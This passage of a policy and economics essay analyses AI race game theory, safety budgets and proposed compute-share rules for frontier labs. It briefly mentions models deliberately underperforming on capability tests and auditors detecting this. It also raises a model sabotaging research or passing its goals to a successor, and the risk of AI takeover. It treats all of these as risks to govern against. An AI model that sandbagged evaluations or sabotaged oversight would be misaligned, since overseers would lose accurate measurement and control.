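Tan adds that rivals will race harder if each thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state puts its own chance of building safe AGI at 50 percent and its rival's at 40 percent, and the loss from unsafe AGI, D, is 100. Going first then seems to reduce the expected loss by 10, which offsets the whole cost of deployment, and the threshold falls from 20 to zero. The people most afraid of a catastrophe can therefore have the strongest motive to hurry, if they trust themselves more than the other side.

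The cancellation occurs because Tan assumes in both payoffs that somebody deploys now, with the same chance of failure whoever it is. In the worked example, a larger D restrains each rival because each controls its own precautions and so has some influence over the risk. Tan's result is most plausible for the last moments of a race between equals who cannot communicate, and less so for the years beforehand, when a state that slows down may persuade its rival to slow down too.

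Tan also claims that "warning shots", meaning disasters well short of extinction, will fail to stop the race because the winner will still take all. This is only partly convincing, even on Tan's own formula, because warning shots can matter when they change beliefs about safety or the rules for dividing the prize. A disaster that only made catastrophe look worse would raise D and change nothing. One that convinced both states that their systems were less safe, cutting π from 0.5 to 0.25, would double the threshold from 20 to 40. If it led them to agree that the loser would get 40 percent of the value, the threshold would rise from 20 to 100.

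Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give another reason for doubt. In their model, companies can withdraw a product that proves unsafe but must pay for part of the damage it caused. Competition can push companies to release too early, as in the other models, but it can also make them wait too long, because each hopes to learn from its rival's experience. When the danger is great enough, no company releases early. Tan's cancellation no longer holds under liability, since a company that waits avoids paying for an accident of its own. The model fits ordinary accidents well but extinction poorly, because nobody could then withdraw the product or collect damages.

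### How much the prize contributes

Rivals have two reasons to go too fast. Each suffers only part of the harm it risks, and each wants the prize for being first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure both. The model covers the takeoff period, when AI that automates its own development goes from coding at an expert level to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. In the model, three companies choose how much compute to give to capability research, while safety research stays at 5 percent.

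Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which racing companies get through this period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 percent. The rule would cut capability research from 50 percent of compute to 0.06 percent. If the rule could add no more than 12 months to the original 18, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

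To explain the gap, Gan asks how much danger a month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. Under the common rule, the delay must reduce cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points to make up for receiving profits a month later. A racing company requires a reduction of about 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 points again make up for later profits, and another 0.5 arise because the company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The remaining 7.5 points make up for its lower odds of winning.

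The contest therefore seems to matter far more than the unshared danger, but Gan built part of this result into the model. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would devote half their compute to capability research, so the contest accounts for whatever the other motives don't. Its share of the difference in catastrophe risk also depends on the order of the calculation, from 91 percent if Gan removes the contest first to 39 percent if Gan removes it second, with an average of 65 percent. When the racing risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent. The safest reading is that both motives matter and each makes the other worse. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would then correct only part of the problem, unless they also lost less by coming second.

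Adding companies again raises the risk. Two racing companies give 11 percent of compute to capability research and run a 53 percent risk, while four or five give as much as the model allows and run an 81 percent risk. If only one of three companies adopts the common rule's slow pace, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent. Total risk then falls to 57 percent, which achieves about a quarter of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible promise by one company would lead its competitors to slow down. In Gan's model, the competitors' response depends on the size of the prize, and they may speed up if it is small enough.

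Gan also finds that companies would choose the slow pace on their own if each published its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, so the contest would disappear. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also give the findings to the rival bloc.

### When safety gains lead to more speed

A breakthrough in safety research can reduce the danger of a race by less than expected, because rivals may respond by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation.

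In the worked example, extra spending on speed completely cancels the benefit of a safety discovery. Suppose the discovery halves the chance of failure at every level of speed, so that a winner who puts x into speed now fails with probability x/2. Speed still helps just as much in winning the race, so with b = 0, two rivals raise their spending on it from 33 to 67 percent, and the probability of failure stays at 33 percent.

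That result depends heavily on the example's simplicity. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, companies' response cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. If each month of safety research yielded a quarter more knowledge and companies kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But companies respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of compute, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Safety research is still well worth doing, but a forecast that leaves out this response will overstate its value.

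Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The signatories promise internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but no limit on speed. If the accord led every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, a far larger change than anyone expects, the companies in Gan's model would take the extra compute from customers. They would also increase capability research, to 75 percent of compute. The risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would fall to about 4 percent.

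The effect may apply to states as much as to companies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of international technology races by Stafford and colleagues, in which investment in safety can raise total risk by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner. Stafford and colleagues also find that races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

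A safety gain that rivals only imagine is worse than a small real one. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. If the two rivals in the worked example wrongly believed that a new checker had halved the danger, they would double their speed just as if it had, and the true risk would rise from 33 to 67 percent.

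Fudenberg and Koh reach the more encouraging conclusion that faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain. In their model, restrained companies advance exactly as fast as safety knowledge does. Better safety research lets them move faster without adding danger, so they have more to lose from a return to racing. They speed up, as in the other models, but only as far as the new knowledge allows. Safety research and limits on speed therefore work better together than either does alone.

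### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Several recent papers argue that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma, or at least that it is one only when the danger is low. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. People who think a pause is impossible often describe the race this way.

A simple case shows why. Suppose two states decide whether to build superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1, a safe win by the rival is worth −1, and a catastrophe is worth −9 to both. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The risk of catastrophe is the same whether one state builds or both do. A state's expected payoffs are then:

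| The state | Its rival | Payoff if the risk is 5% | Payoff if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Pauses | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Builds | Builds | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Pauses | Builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At a risk of 5 percent, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by building whatever its rival does. At 20 percent, a selfish state does better by building only if its rival builds, since building alone would bring it an expected loss. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for hares if they doubt one another. It has two stable outcomes, one where both states build and one where both pause, and both states prefer the second.

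The game changes when the risk of catastrophe reaches W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from catastrophe. Here W is 1 and D is 9, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. The harm from losing the race does not affect this threshold, but it does affect how much a state fears being deceived.

The table also shows that Tan's argument applies only when the rival builds. In that case, the expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether the state builds or pauses, so it doesn't affect the choice. When the rival pauses, the expected loss does matter, because the state's own decision determines whether there is any danger at all. Tan accepts a version of this point. He cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first, but replies that the model describes the choice before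 a race begins. His own model treats the rival's acceleration as given.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion with a more demanding model, in which companies are already racing and can pause or resume at any time. They study two outcomes, racing and restraint. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, both are stable when it is intermediate, and only restraint is stable when it is high. They analyse profit-seeking companies but think the results might extend to the United States and China. However, the companies in the model see each other's progress and know how dangerous each level of capability is, while real governments know less.

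*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each of two states either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Four situations can arise, depending on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the harm from losing control is great enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it is somewhat smaller, both pause if they trust each other. In the third situation, the leader pauses while the trailing state gambles on overtaking it. In the fourth, most likely when the states are nearly level, both race.

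Roussel and colleagues show that a moratorium can serve a state's selfish interests, but not that one would do so today, and they concede that the room for one now looks limited. They expect that room to grow because fear of AI is growing, citing open letters and opinion polls. Polls are weak evidence of how a government would weigh the loss of control against military advantage. Two of the researchers are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, so readers may want to treat the forecast with more caution than the mathematics.

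### What the disagreement depends on

Tan assumes that the first state to control AGI will dominate its rival completely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, partly because solving alignment would remove only one of several catastrophic risks. People could still misuse an obedient AGI, states could go to war to stop a rival from getting it, and smaller harms could accumulate. The winner of the race would still face these dangers. If its advantage is also incomplete or slow to arrive, the loser has less to fear and both states can be more cautious. Nobody has built AGI, so there is little evidence about how large the advantage would be, and governments may race for a decisive advantage that does not exist.

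They also differ about whether a rival's conduct is fixed. If China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, American restraint does little except weaken the US position in the race, but it may be worthwhile if China's choice depends on what it sees the United States doing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the second view. In the experiment, pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but raised that player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

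Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the limit was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that cautious people would play more safely. The data supported neither prediction. But a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so, and players who had fallen behind took more risks than those who were ahead. The researchers had not planned the analyses that found these patterns, and the volunteers were risking a private setback in a game, not a shared catastrophe. Still, people who copy their opponent's last move can settle into either caution or recklessness, depending largely on how they begin.

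Finally, each side's choice depends on how much danger it perceives, and their estimates may differ. Suppose one government in the table puts the risk at 20 percent and the other at 5. The first would pause if it could count on the second to do the same, but the second would build even if it were certain that the first had paused. Knowing this, the first would build too. Greater trust would not help, because the first government would be right to expect the second to build. Evidence that raised the second government's estimate above 10 percent would give it a selfish reason to pause.

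## Deciding how large the safety budget should be

A government can base its safety budget on the value it already places on avoiding a death. US agencies generally use about $10 million when they write health, safety and environmental rules. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, and removing a tenth of that risk justifies spending at most $10,000 per person.

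US GDP is about $86,000 per person, so spending 1 percent of GDP on AI safety for ten years would cost about $8,600 per American. If AI had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and each life were valued at $10 million, the benefit would match the cost if the programme removed slightly less than a tenth of that risk. If it removed only a hundredth, the benefit would be $1,000 per person.

### Jones's calculation

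In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones turns this reasoning into a model. He assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much income a society should give up to make it safer. He uses Covid-19 as a rough benchmark. Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP, mainly through reduced economic activity, to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent.

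In the model, a single danger arrives after T years. Until then people spend a share s of their income on reducing it, which lowers their consumption but raises their chance of survival. With Jones's formula slightly rearranged, the remaining risk is

δ₀(1 − φ) + δ₀φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable share that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending a year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

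The best budget is the one at which another dollar of safety spending is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption. Jones reports these results:

| Assumptions | Best budget, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
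| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best safety budget is smaller if spending is either less or more effective than in the baseline. If spending works badly, each dollar buys too little safety to be justified, and if it works very well, a smaller budget removes most of the risk. Jones finds that the best budget falls to zero if spending is five times less effective than in the baseline, or if the initial risk is only 0.1 percent.

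Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with initial risks between 0 and 2 percent and a wide range of effectiveness. The average budget was 8.1 percent of GDP. About a third of the simulations gave a budget of zero, and 65 percent gave at least 1 percent of GDP, which Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts at more than $310 billion a year. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion.

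### A problem with the units

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones uses. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $136,000 per person. At that value of life, removing the entire 1 percent risk would be worth only $100,000 per person, and this programme would remove just a third of it.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but the model counts ten years of sacrifice as one. Counting all ten makes the spending ten times as expensive relative to its benefits. With the rest of the baseline unchanged, the best budget is then zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. Most of the simulations would also give a best budget of zero.

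A large budget is still justified if the risk is higher. With the units corrected, a 5 percent risk justifies spending 8.3 percent of GDP, and a 10 percent risk justifies 15.8 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Some of them may have been estimating the risk over a longer period than the next decade.

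Jones's formula probably also understates what a small budget can do, because it makes the first billion dollars hardly more effective than the hundredth billion. In practice, funders can start with the most promising projects. Removing a 1 percent risk would be worth about $34 trillion to 340 million Americans, so a programme costing $1 billion a year for ten years would break even if it removed 1/3,400 of that risk. The case for spending billions is therefore much stronger than the case for spending hundreds of billions.

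Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that, even without concern for the distant future, standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters.

### A third of research budgets

Setting safety spending at a fixed fraction of the R&D budget avoids the need to agree on the size of the risk. The best-known proposal is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), where the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers call on major technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use.

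The third is a share of each organisation's budget for AI research and development, which presumably includes salaries as well as compute and excludes the cost of serving customers. It would cover much more than the work Anthropic labelled as safety when it arrived at 6 percent of R&D compute. Bengio and colleagues include research on making models honest and reliable, understanding how they work, testing them for dangerous abilities, reducing bias, and defending society against attacks that use AI.

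Bengio and colleagues argue that developers cannot solve these problems simply by training bigger models, and that the problems are unlikely to disappear as AI improves. They cite estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, and they think preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. These are good reasons to spend more, but they do not show why the share should be a third instead of a fifth or a half. The paper describes a third as comparable to what organisations spend on capabilities, so the number is best read as a judgement that the two aims deserve similar effort.

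Setting the safety budget at a third of AI R&D can give a very different total from setting it at 1 percent of US GDP. For the two to be equal, the organisations covered would have to spend more than $930 billion a year on AI R&D. That is more than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in buildings and equipment in 2026.

If the safety budget is a fraction of research spending, it grows automatically with the research that creates the danger. It also shrinks with that research, which can be perverse. Suppose a company spends $20 billion on capability research and $10 billion on safety. If it halves capability research out of caution, the rule lets it halve safety research too, just when it has gained time to do more. A regulator could prevent this by also setting a minimum safety budget in dollars or chips.

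In November 2026, Gan reviewed earlier commitments of compute to safety. He cites the one-third proposal but names no government or company that has adopted it. OpenAI apparently failed to keep even its smaller pledge of 20 percent. Anthropic would need more than five times its labelled safety compute to reach a third of its R&D compute. The AI Futures Project has since proposed minimum shares of compute instead.

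### Why a company's number is smaller

If a catastrophe destroyed a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion, its shareholders would lose $1 trillion, so removing a 1 percent risk of this is worth $10 billion to them. If the company has 5,000 employees, counting their lives at $10 million each adds another $0.5 billion. The same reduction in risk is worth $34 trillion to Americans as a whole, more than 3,000 times the combined value to shareholders and employees.

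The company would spend even less than $10.5 billion, because it is trying to win a race and its own safety research may do little to reduce the danger from its rivals' models.

An American cost-benefit calculation also undercounts the harm, because it leaves out the more than 95 percent of potential victims who live outside the United States.

Companies' incentives also affect which research they do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of AI companies' published safety research, counted nine papers on safety evaluations, three on honest AI, two on designing systems to be safe from the start, and none on safety when several AI systems interact. Unpublished work might fill some of these gaps. Still, a public funder will usually get more for its money by supporting work that companies neglect than by adding to what they already do.

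### Whether the field can use the money

A budget reduces risk only if capable people have useful things to do with it. Private donations to AI safety grew from around $9 million in 2017 to more than $400 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving alone, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient, the largest funder in the field, plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. Even if it then doubled its giving every year, it would take more than eight years to reach the $310 billion a year that Jones's 1 percent implies.

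Coefficient already has trouble spending its money. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writes that a new member of its AI staff would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hires one person fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. Some important projects attract no good applications, so its staff have to design them and find someone to run them.

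One reader replied that five organisations could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that good groups can lack money because they want other donors too, because further spending on them would not meet Coefficient's standard, or because nobody has had time to review them. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, and 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient, so both have some reason to stress the shortage of staff. But even if the reader was right, the extra $50 million would be only 5 percent of Coefficient's planned AI grants for the year.

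Usable ideas may be scarce as well. Peter Favaloro made grants for technical safety research at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called. In an earlier online comment, he wrote that the organisation had been surprised to find so few excellent projects ready to fund. Junior researchers are easier to find than experienced ones who can supervise them, so a sudden increase in funding could produce a lot of weak research.

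AI companies face a somewhat different limit, because they can use AI to do research, turning compute into results with fewer people. But people still have to decide which questions matter and which results to trust. A sensible budget would therefore rise quickly but in steps, with each increase depending on whether the last one paid for useful work. It would also fund training and experienced supervisors early, since these take the longest to develop.

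### The argument for going faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that safety does not necessarily require slower progress. If existing technology is already dangerous, halting progress leaves society exposed to that danger, and faster growth may bring it to safety sooner.

Suppose technology has to pass through ten dangerous levels, and each carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe for every year the world spends there. If the world spends a year at each level, the total risk is about 10 percent. If it moves twice as fast, the risk is about 5 percent. If it stops at the first level, the risk keeps growing and reaches 63 percent after a century.

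Wealth strengthens the effect because richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they will pay more for safety. Risk can then rise at first and fall later, as pollution has in some countries. In an illustrative simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, today's risk is about 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

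The argument depends on several conditions, the most important being that danger comes mainly from living with a technology rather than developing it. If each of the ten steps carried a 1 percent risk however long it took, the total would be about 10 percent at any speed. Rushing could also make each step more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in the newer version of their paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth raises the risk from development if the danger increases more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

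Safeguards must also keep pace with dangerous technology. In one of their examples, safeguards improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and an avoidable catastrophe becomes certain. An AI race looks a lot like this example when companies speed up capability research without a matching increase in safety research.

Finally, wealth helps only if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people grow richer, and if governments respond by paying for safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that faster growth raises the danger of extinction in a world run by advanced AI that does nothing to reduce such risks. Rivalry can also prevent governments from paying for safety. In a 2019 online discussion of an early draft of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive spending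 on dangerous technology however rich a society becomes.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people who live through the dangerous period give up an ever larger share of their potential consumption for safety, so the argument supports a large safety budget. They say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. The newsletter *Faster, please!* went further than they do, concluding in *AI acceleration* that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". Trammell and Aschenbrenner's claim about speed in their December 2025 version is more limited. They find that some growth is usually safer than none, but above a certain rate, more growth means more risk.

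For AI, whether to delay depends on how much the extra time would reduce the risk. If the world already faces a 0.1 percent risk each year, delaying a safer future by one year adds at most about 0.1 percentage points to the total risk. The delay would make the world safer overall if another year of safety research cut the risk from AI by more than that. If the risk from AI is 5 percent, as the surveyed researchers think, that year of research would need to remove only about a fiftieth of it.

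## Writing minimum shares for customers and safety research

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a rule that would give safety researchers more time. The US government would require each frontier company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which the company would have to publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research.

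The group wrote the proposal in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on pacing. The group describes its ideas as tentative and its percentages as examples.

The table applies the rule and two variants to a company with 100,000 chips. The "no rule" column uses the division that Gan assumes for an unregulated company.

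| Use | No rule | 70/25/5 | 80/20 | All for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 45,000 | 70,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Safety research | 5,000 | 25,000 | Whatever the company chooses | 0 |
| Capability research | 50,000 | 5,000 | The rest of the 20,000 | 0 |

Under the 70/25/5 rule, capability research loses nine-tenths of its chips but slows by less than that, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a company needs four times the chips to work twice as fast. Cutting research from 50 percent of compute to 5 percent would therefore slow it to about a third of its original speed. The takeoff period would last about 33 months instead of 18 by Gan's formula, which also accounts for growing compute and for models that speed up research.

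The company can still earn money, because most of the chips it moves out of capability research go to serving customers. In the example it has 56 percent more compute to sell, so its revenue rises unless the price falls by more than 36 percent. Prices would probably fall somewhat, since every company under the rule would have more to sell. Later the company would lose income because its better models would arrive late, but so would its domestic rivals. The change would be bigger for Anthropic than for the company in the example, because Anthropic devotes a much smaller share of its compute to paying customers. The regulator would also have to decide whether free users count as customers. If they do, a company with too few paying customers could meet the minimum by giving its service away.

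A rule written in percentages loosens as companies buy more chips. If the company's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, its 5 percent will amount to 50,000 of today's chips after about 20 months, as many as it used for capability research before the rule. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to measure how capable the models are and adjust the shares. It suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, plus some private tests that companies can't prepare for. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests on purpose, but the group thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the models further on AI research tasks and having AI systems review the company's research.

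### Raising the customer minimum to 100 percent

If the customer minimum is 100 percent, the rule becomes a pause, because the company has no compute left for training and any chips that customers don't need stay idle. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap until the government can run a better rule. The advantage of a 100 percent minimum is that auditors have only one thing to check.

Even so, a company could generate training data and store it for later. Its engineers could also keep making existing models more efficient, so that the same chips would do more when the pause ended.

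The greater drawback is that safety researchers lose their chips too. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause with all compute serving customers lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 63 percent. If the company instead moves its capability chips to safety research during the pause, the chance falls to about 20 percent. The AI Futures Project would like to allow safety research during the pause, but then someone has to check that the work really is safety research.

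### The 80/20 split

A week earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had described a simpler rule in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies would use 80 percent of their compute for customers and 20 percent for all research and training. He thought they were using perhaps half for research and training at the time, and guessed that the limit would slow AI progress by 25 to 50 percent. His guess is reasonable, since Gan's square-root assumption gives 37 percent if the whole 20 percent goes to capability research. Kokotajlo stressed that he had not worked the idea out in detail.

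This is attractive because an inspector would only have to distinguish serving customers from everything else. Kokotajlo thinks that the government could start almost immediately and that customers would pay slightly lower prices. He adds that progress at half of today's pace would still be among the fastest technological changes in history.

But the 80/20 rule doesn't protect safety research. Suppose the company in the table keeps 5,000 chips for safety research and 15,000 for capability research. If it abandoned safety research, it could use all 20,000 for capability and work about 15 percent faster, which a company in a close race would find hard to resist.

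Dean and Larsen propose capping capability research directly, so that a company already at the cap gains no capability compute by cutting safety research. They estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a more lasting system. The drawback of a cap is that somebody must decide which projects count as capability research.

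### Publication instead of classification

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could make that decision well, because the company knows far more about its own research and many projects will improve both safety and capability. Under its rule, the company would publish the results and code of everything it runs on its safety chips, and auditors would mainly check that it had done so. The company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

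Requiring companies to publish their safety research makes it unprofitable to disguise capability research as safety work. Suppose a new training method takes $10 million of compute to discover, and would be worth $30 million to the company as a secret but only $6 million once every competitor can use it. A company that has to publish would not fund a project to discover the method, even if it could label the project safety research. It would still fund a safety project that happened to produce the same method, and its competitors would then get the method too.

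The group would start the safety minimum at about 5 percent, low enough that companies would do little harm if they spent it all on capability research. Companies would publish their code by default, except for types agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design. A researcher who wanted to withhold more could appeal to the auditors, who would see the full records and insist on publication of anything that advanced capability. Once the arrangement was producing safety research without much capability progress, the government would raise the minimum to 25 percent.

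During the trial, however, a 70 percent customer minimum and a 5 percent safety minimum would leave up to 25 percent for capability research. Under Gan's assumption, this would slow research by only 29 percent. To limit capability research to 5 percent from the start, a government would have to set the customer minimum at 90 percent.

Publication may also make the research less useful. Suppose a safety team wants to know whether its company's newest training method teaches models to deceive people. If publishing the study would reveal the method, the company will prefer to study an older method, which may not have the same fault. Exceptions to the publication requirement would let the team study the new method, but each exception gives the company a way to hide capability work.

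The AI Futures Project is unsure how to strike this balance. It considers another design about as promising. Safety research would stay secret, and auditors would confirm that it is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using the results in its best models. The government would then adjust the minimum based on those estimates. This would keep the research relevant, but it would rely on the kind of judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

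### Ways to evade the shares

A customer minimum controls who receives a model's output but not how they use it. If a friendly firm bought the answers produced by 10,000 chips and sold the best ones back as training data, the company in the table could triple the compute behind its capability research and still meet the minimum. The company would benefit similarly from training on its own records of customer use.

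The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on anything they keep from serving customers. Taken literally, the second promise could stop a company from using real cases of misuse to train its models to refuse dangerous requests. Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure suggests a milder approach. It reports how much of the customer compute produces material that the company trains on, and a regulator could count that compute as capability research.

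Honest safety research can weaken the rule too. When the AI Futures Project modelled the 70/25/5 rule, it assumed that by-products of the safety work would speed up capability research as much as another 5 percent of compute. Capability research would then have the equivalent of 10 percent, which by Gan's formula would shorten the takeoff period from 33 months to about 28. The 5 percent estimate may be too low, because publication gives each company its competitors' by-products as well as its own.

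Companies could also use chips that auditors don't know about. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that hidden chips threaten nearly every limit on AI research, including limits that aren't defined in terms of compute. He recommends that outside auditors verify compute reports like the ones Dean and Larsen propose. But even if auditors reduced their error to the 6 percent that Dean and Larsen hope for, a company whose capability research is capped at 5 percent could more than double it undetected. The same error would matter less under a cap of 15 or 20 percent.

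Auditors also need access that companies can't withdraw. The AI Futures Project wants them to have roughly the access of a trusted employee, though it thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties for cheating were severe. A commenter on the project's blog pointed out that the only example of such access, which Anthropic gave to the testing organisation METR, was voluntary. A company could cooperate until an audit threatened its training plans and then stop. Another commenter noted that bank examiners have a legal right of entry, which seems the obvious model.

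Minimum shares also face a legal obstacle. The group says the government could already require pacing with little preparation. One reader replied that no federal statute mentions compute shares, that courts would probably reject an attempt to extend emergency powers to them, and that a new law and its detailed rules would take four to six years. Others answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. The first reader is probably right that the rule needs new legislation, but the time estimate assumes ordinary politics. Companies could adopt the shares voluntarily in the meantime, and the AI Futures Project thinks an agreement between companies or action by a state government might be enough for some of its proposals.

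### Slowing at the wrong stage

A fixed percentage adds most of its delay while models are still relatively weak. By Gan's formula, the 70/25/5 rule adds about 15 months to the takeoff period. About 14 of those months come in the first half of the capability range and only one in the second half, where Gan's scenario places three-quarters of the danger. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious defect because it would rather have the extra time late in the takeoff period, when moving too fast is most dangerous and stronger models could help with safety research.

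Gan's results make the defect look less serious. Gan tests minimum shares of 25 percent for safety and 67.3 percent for customers, leaving 7.7 percent for capability research so that the delay is exactly a year. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 16 percent. The early months are valuable because the company spends them on safety research, and in the model what it learns protects every later system. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, the chance would still fall to 28 percent. If safety research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the chance to about 80 percent, since people would be exposed to each dangerous model for longer.

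So the objection is strongest if research on today's models teaches little about later ones. Nobody has measured how much it teaches.

The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether it should begin now, but all favour an immediate trial.

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the blogger ptd (2026) proposes that companies promise 25 percent of their compute to safety once models score 205 on the ECI, and more as the score rises. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and ptd cites an estimate of 210 for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. Companies might agree to this plan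 because they would not have to set aside the compute yet. But ptd admits that the plan is not enough, and in Gan's model, safety research that starts so late has little danger left to prevent.

### Using only older models for AI research

The AI Futures Project's alternative to minimum shares is to let companies use a model in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A company that finished a model in January 2027 could sell it immediately but could not use it to help build a successor until October. The public would have the model before the company's own researchers did, and the rule would also delay any opportunity for the model to sabotage research or pass on its own goals to its successor.

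The effect of the waiting period depends on how fast AI is improving. If the speed that models add to research doubled every three months, nine-month-old models would add an eighth as much as the newest ones. If it doubled every 18 months, they would add about 70 percent as much. The rule is therefore strictest in a rapid takeoff, and people who doubt that one is coming can expect to lose little by accepting it. The AI Futures Project expects progress to be faster under this rule than under minimum shares at low capability, and slower at high capability. Gan finds that the waiting period would have to be 21 months to delay development by a year, so nine months would probably delay it less than the 70/25/5 rule would.

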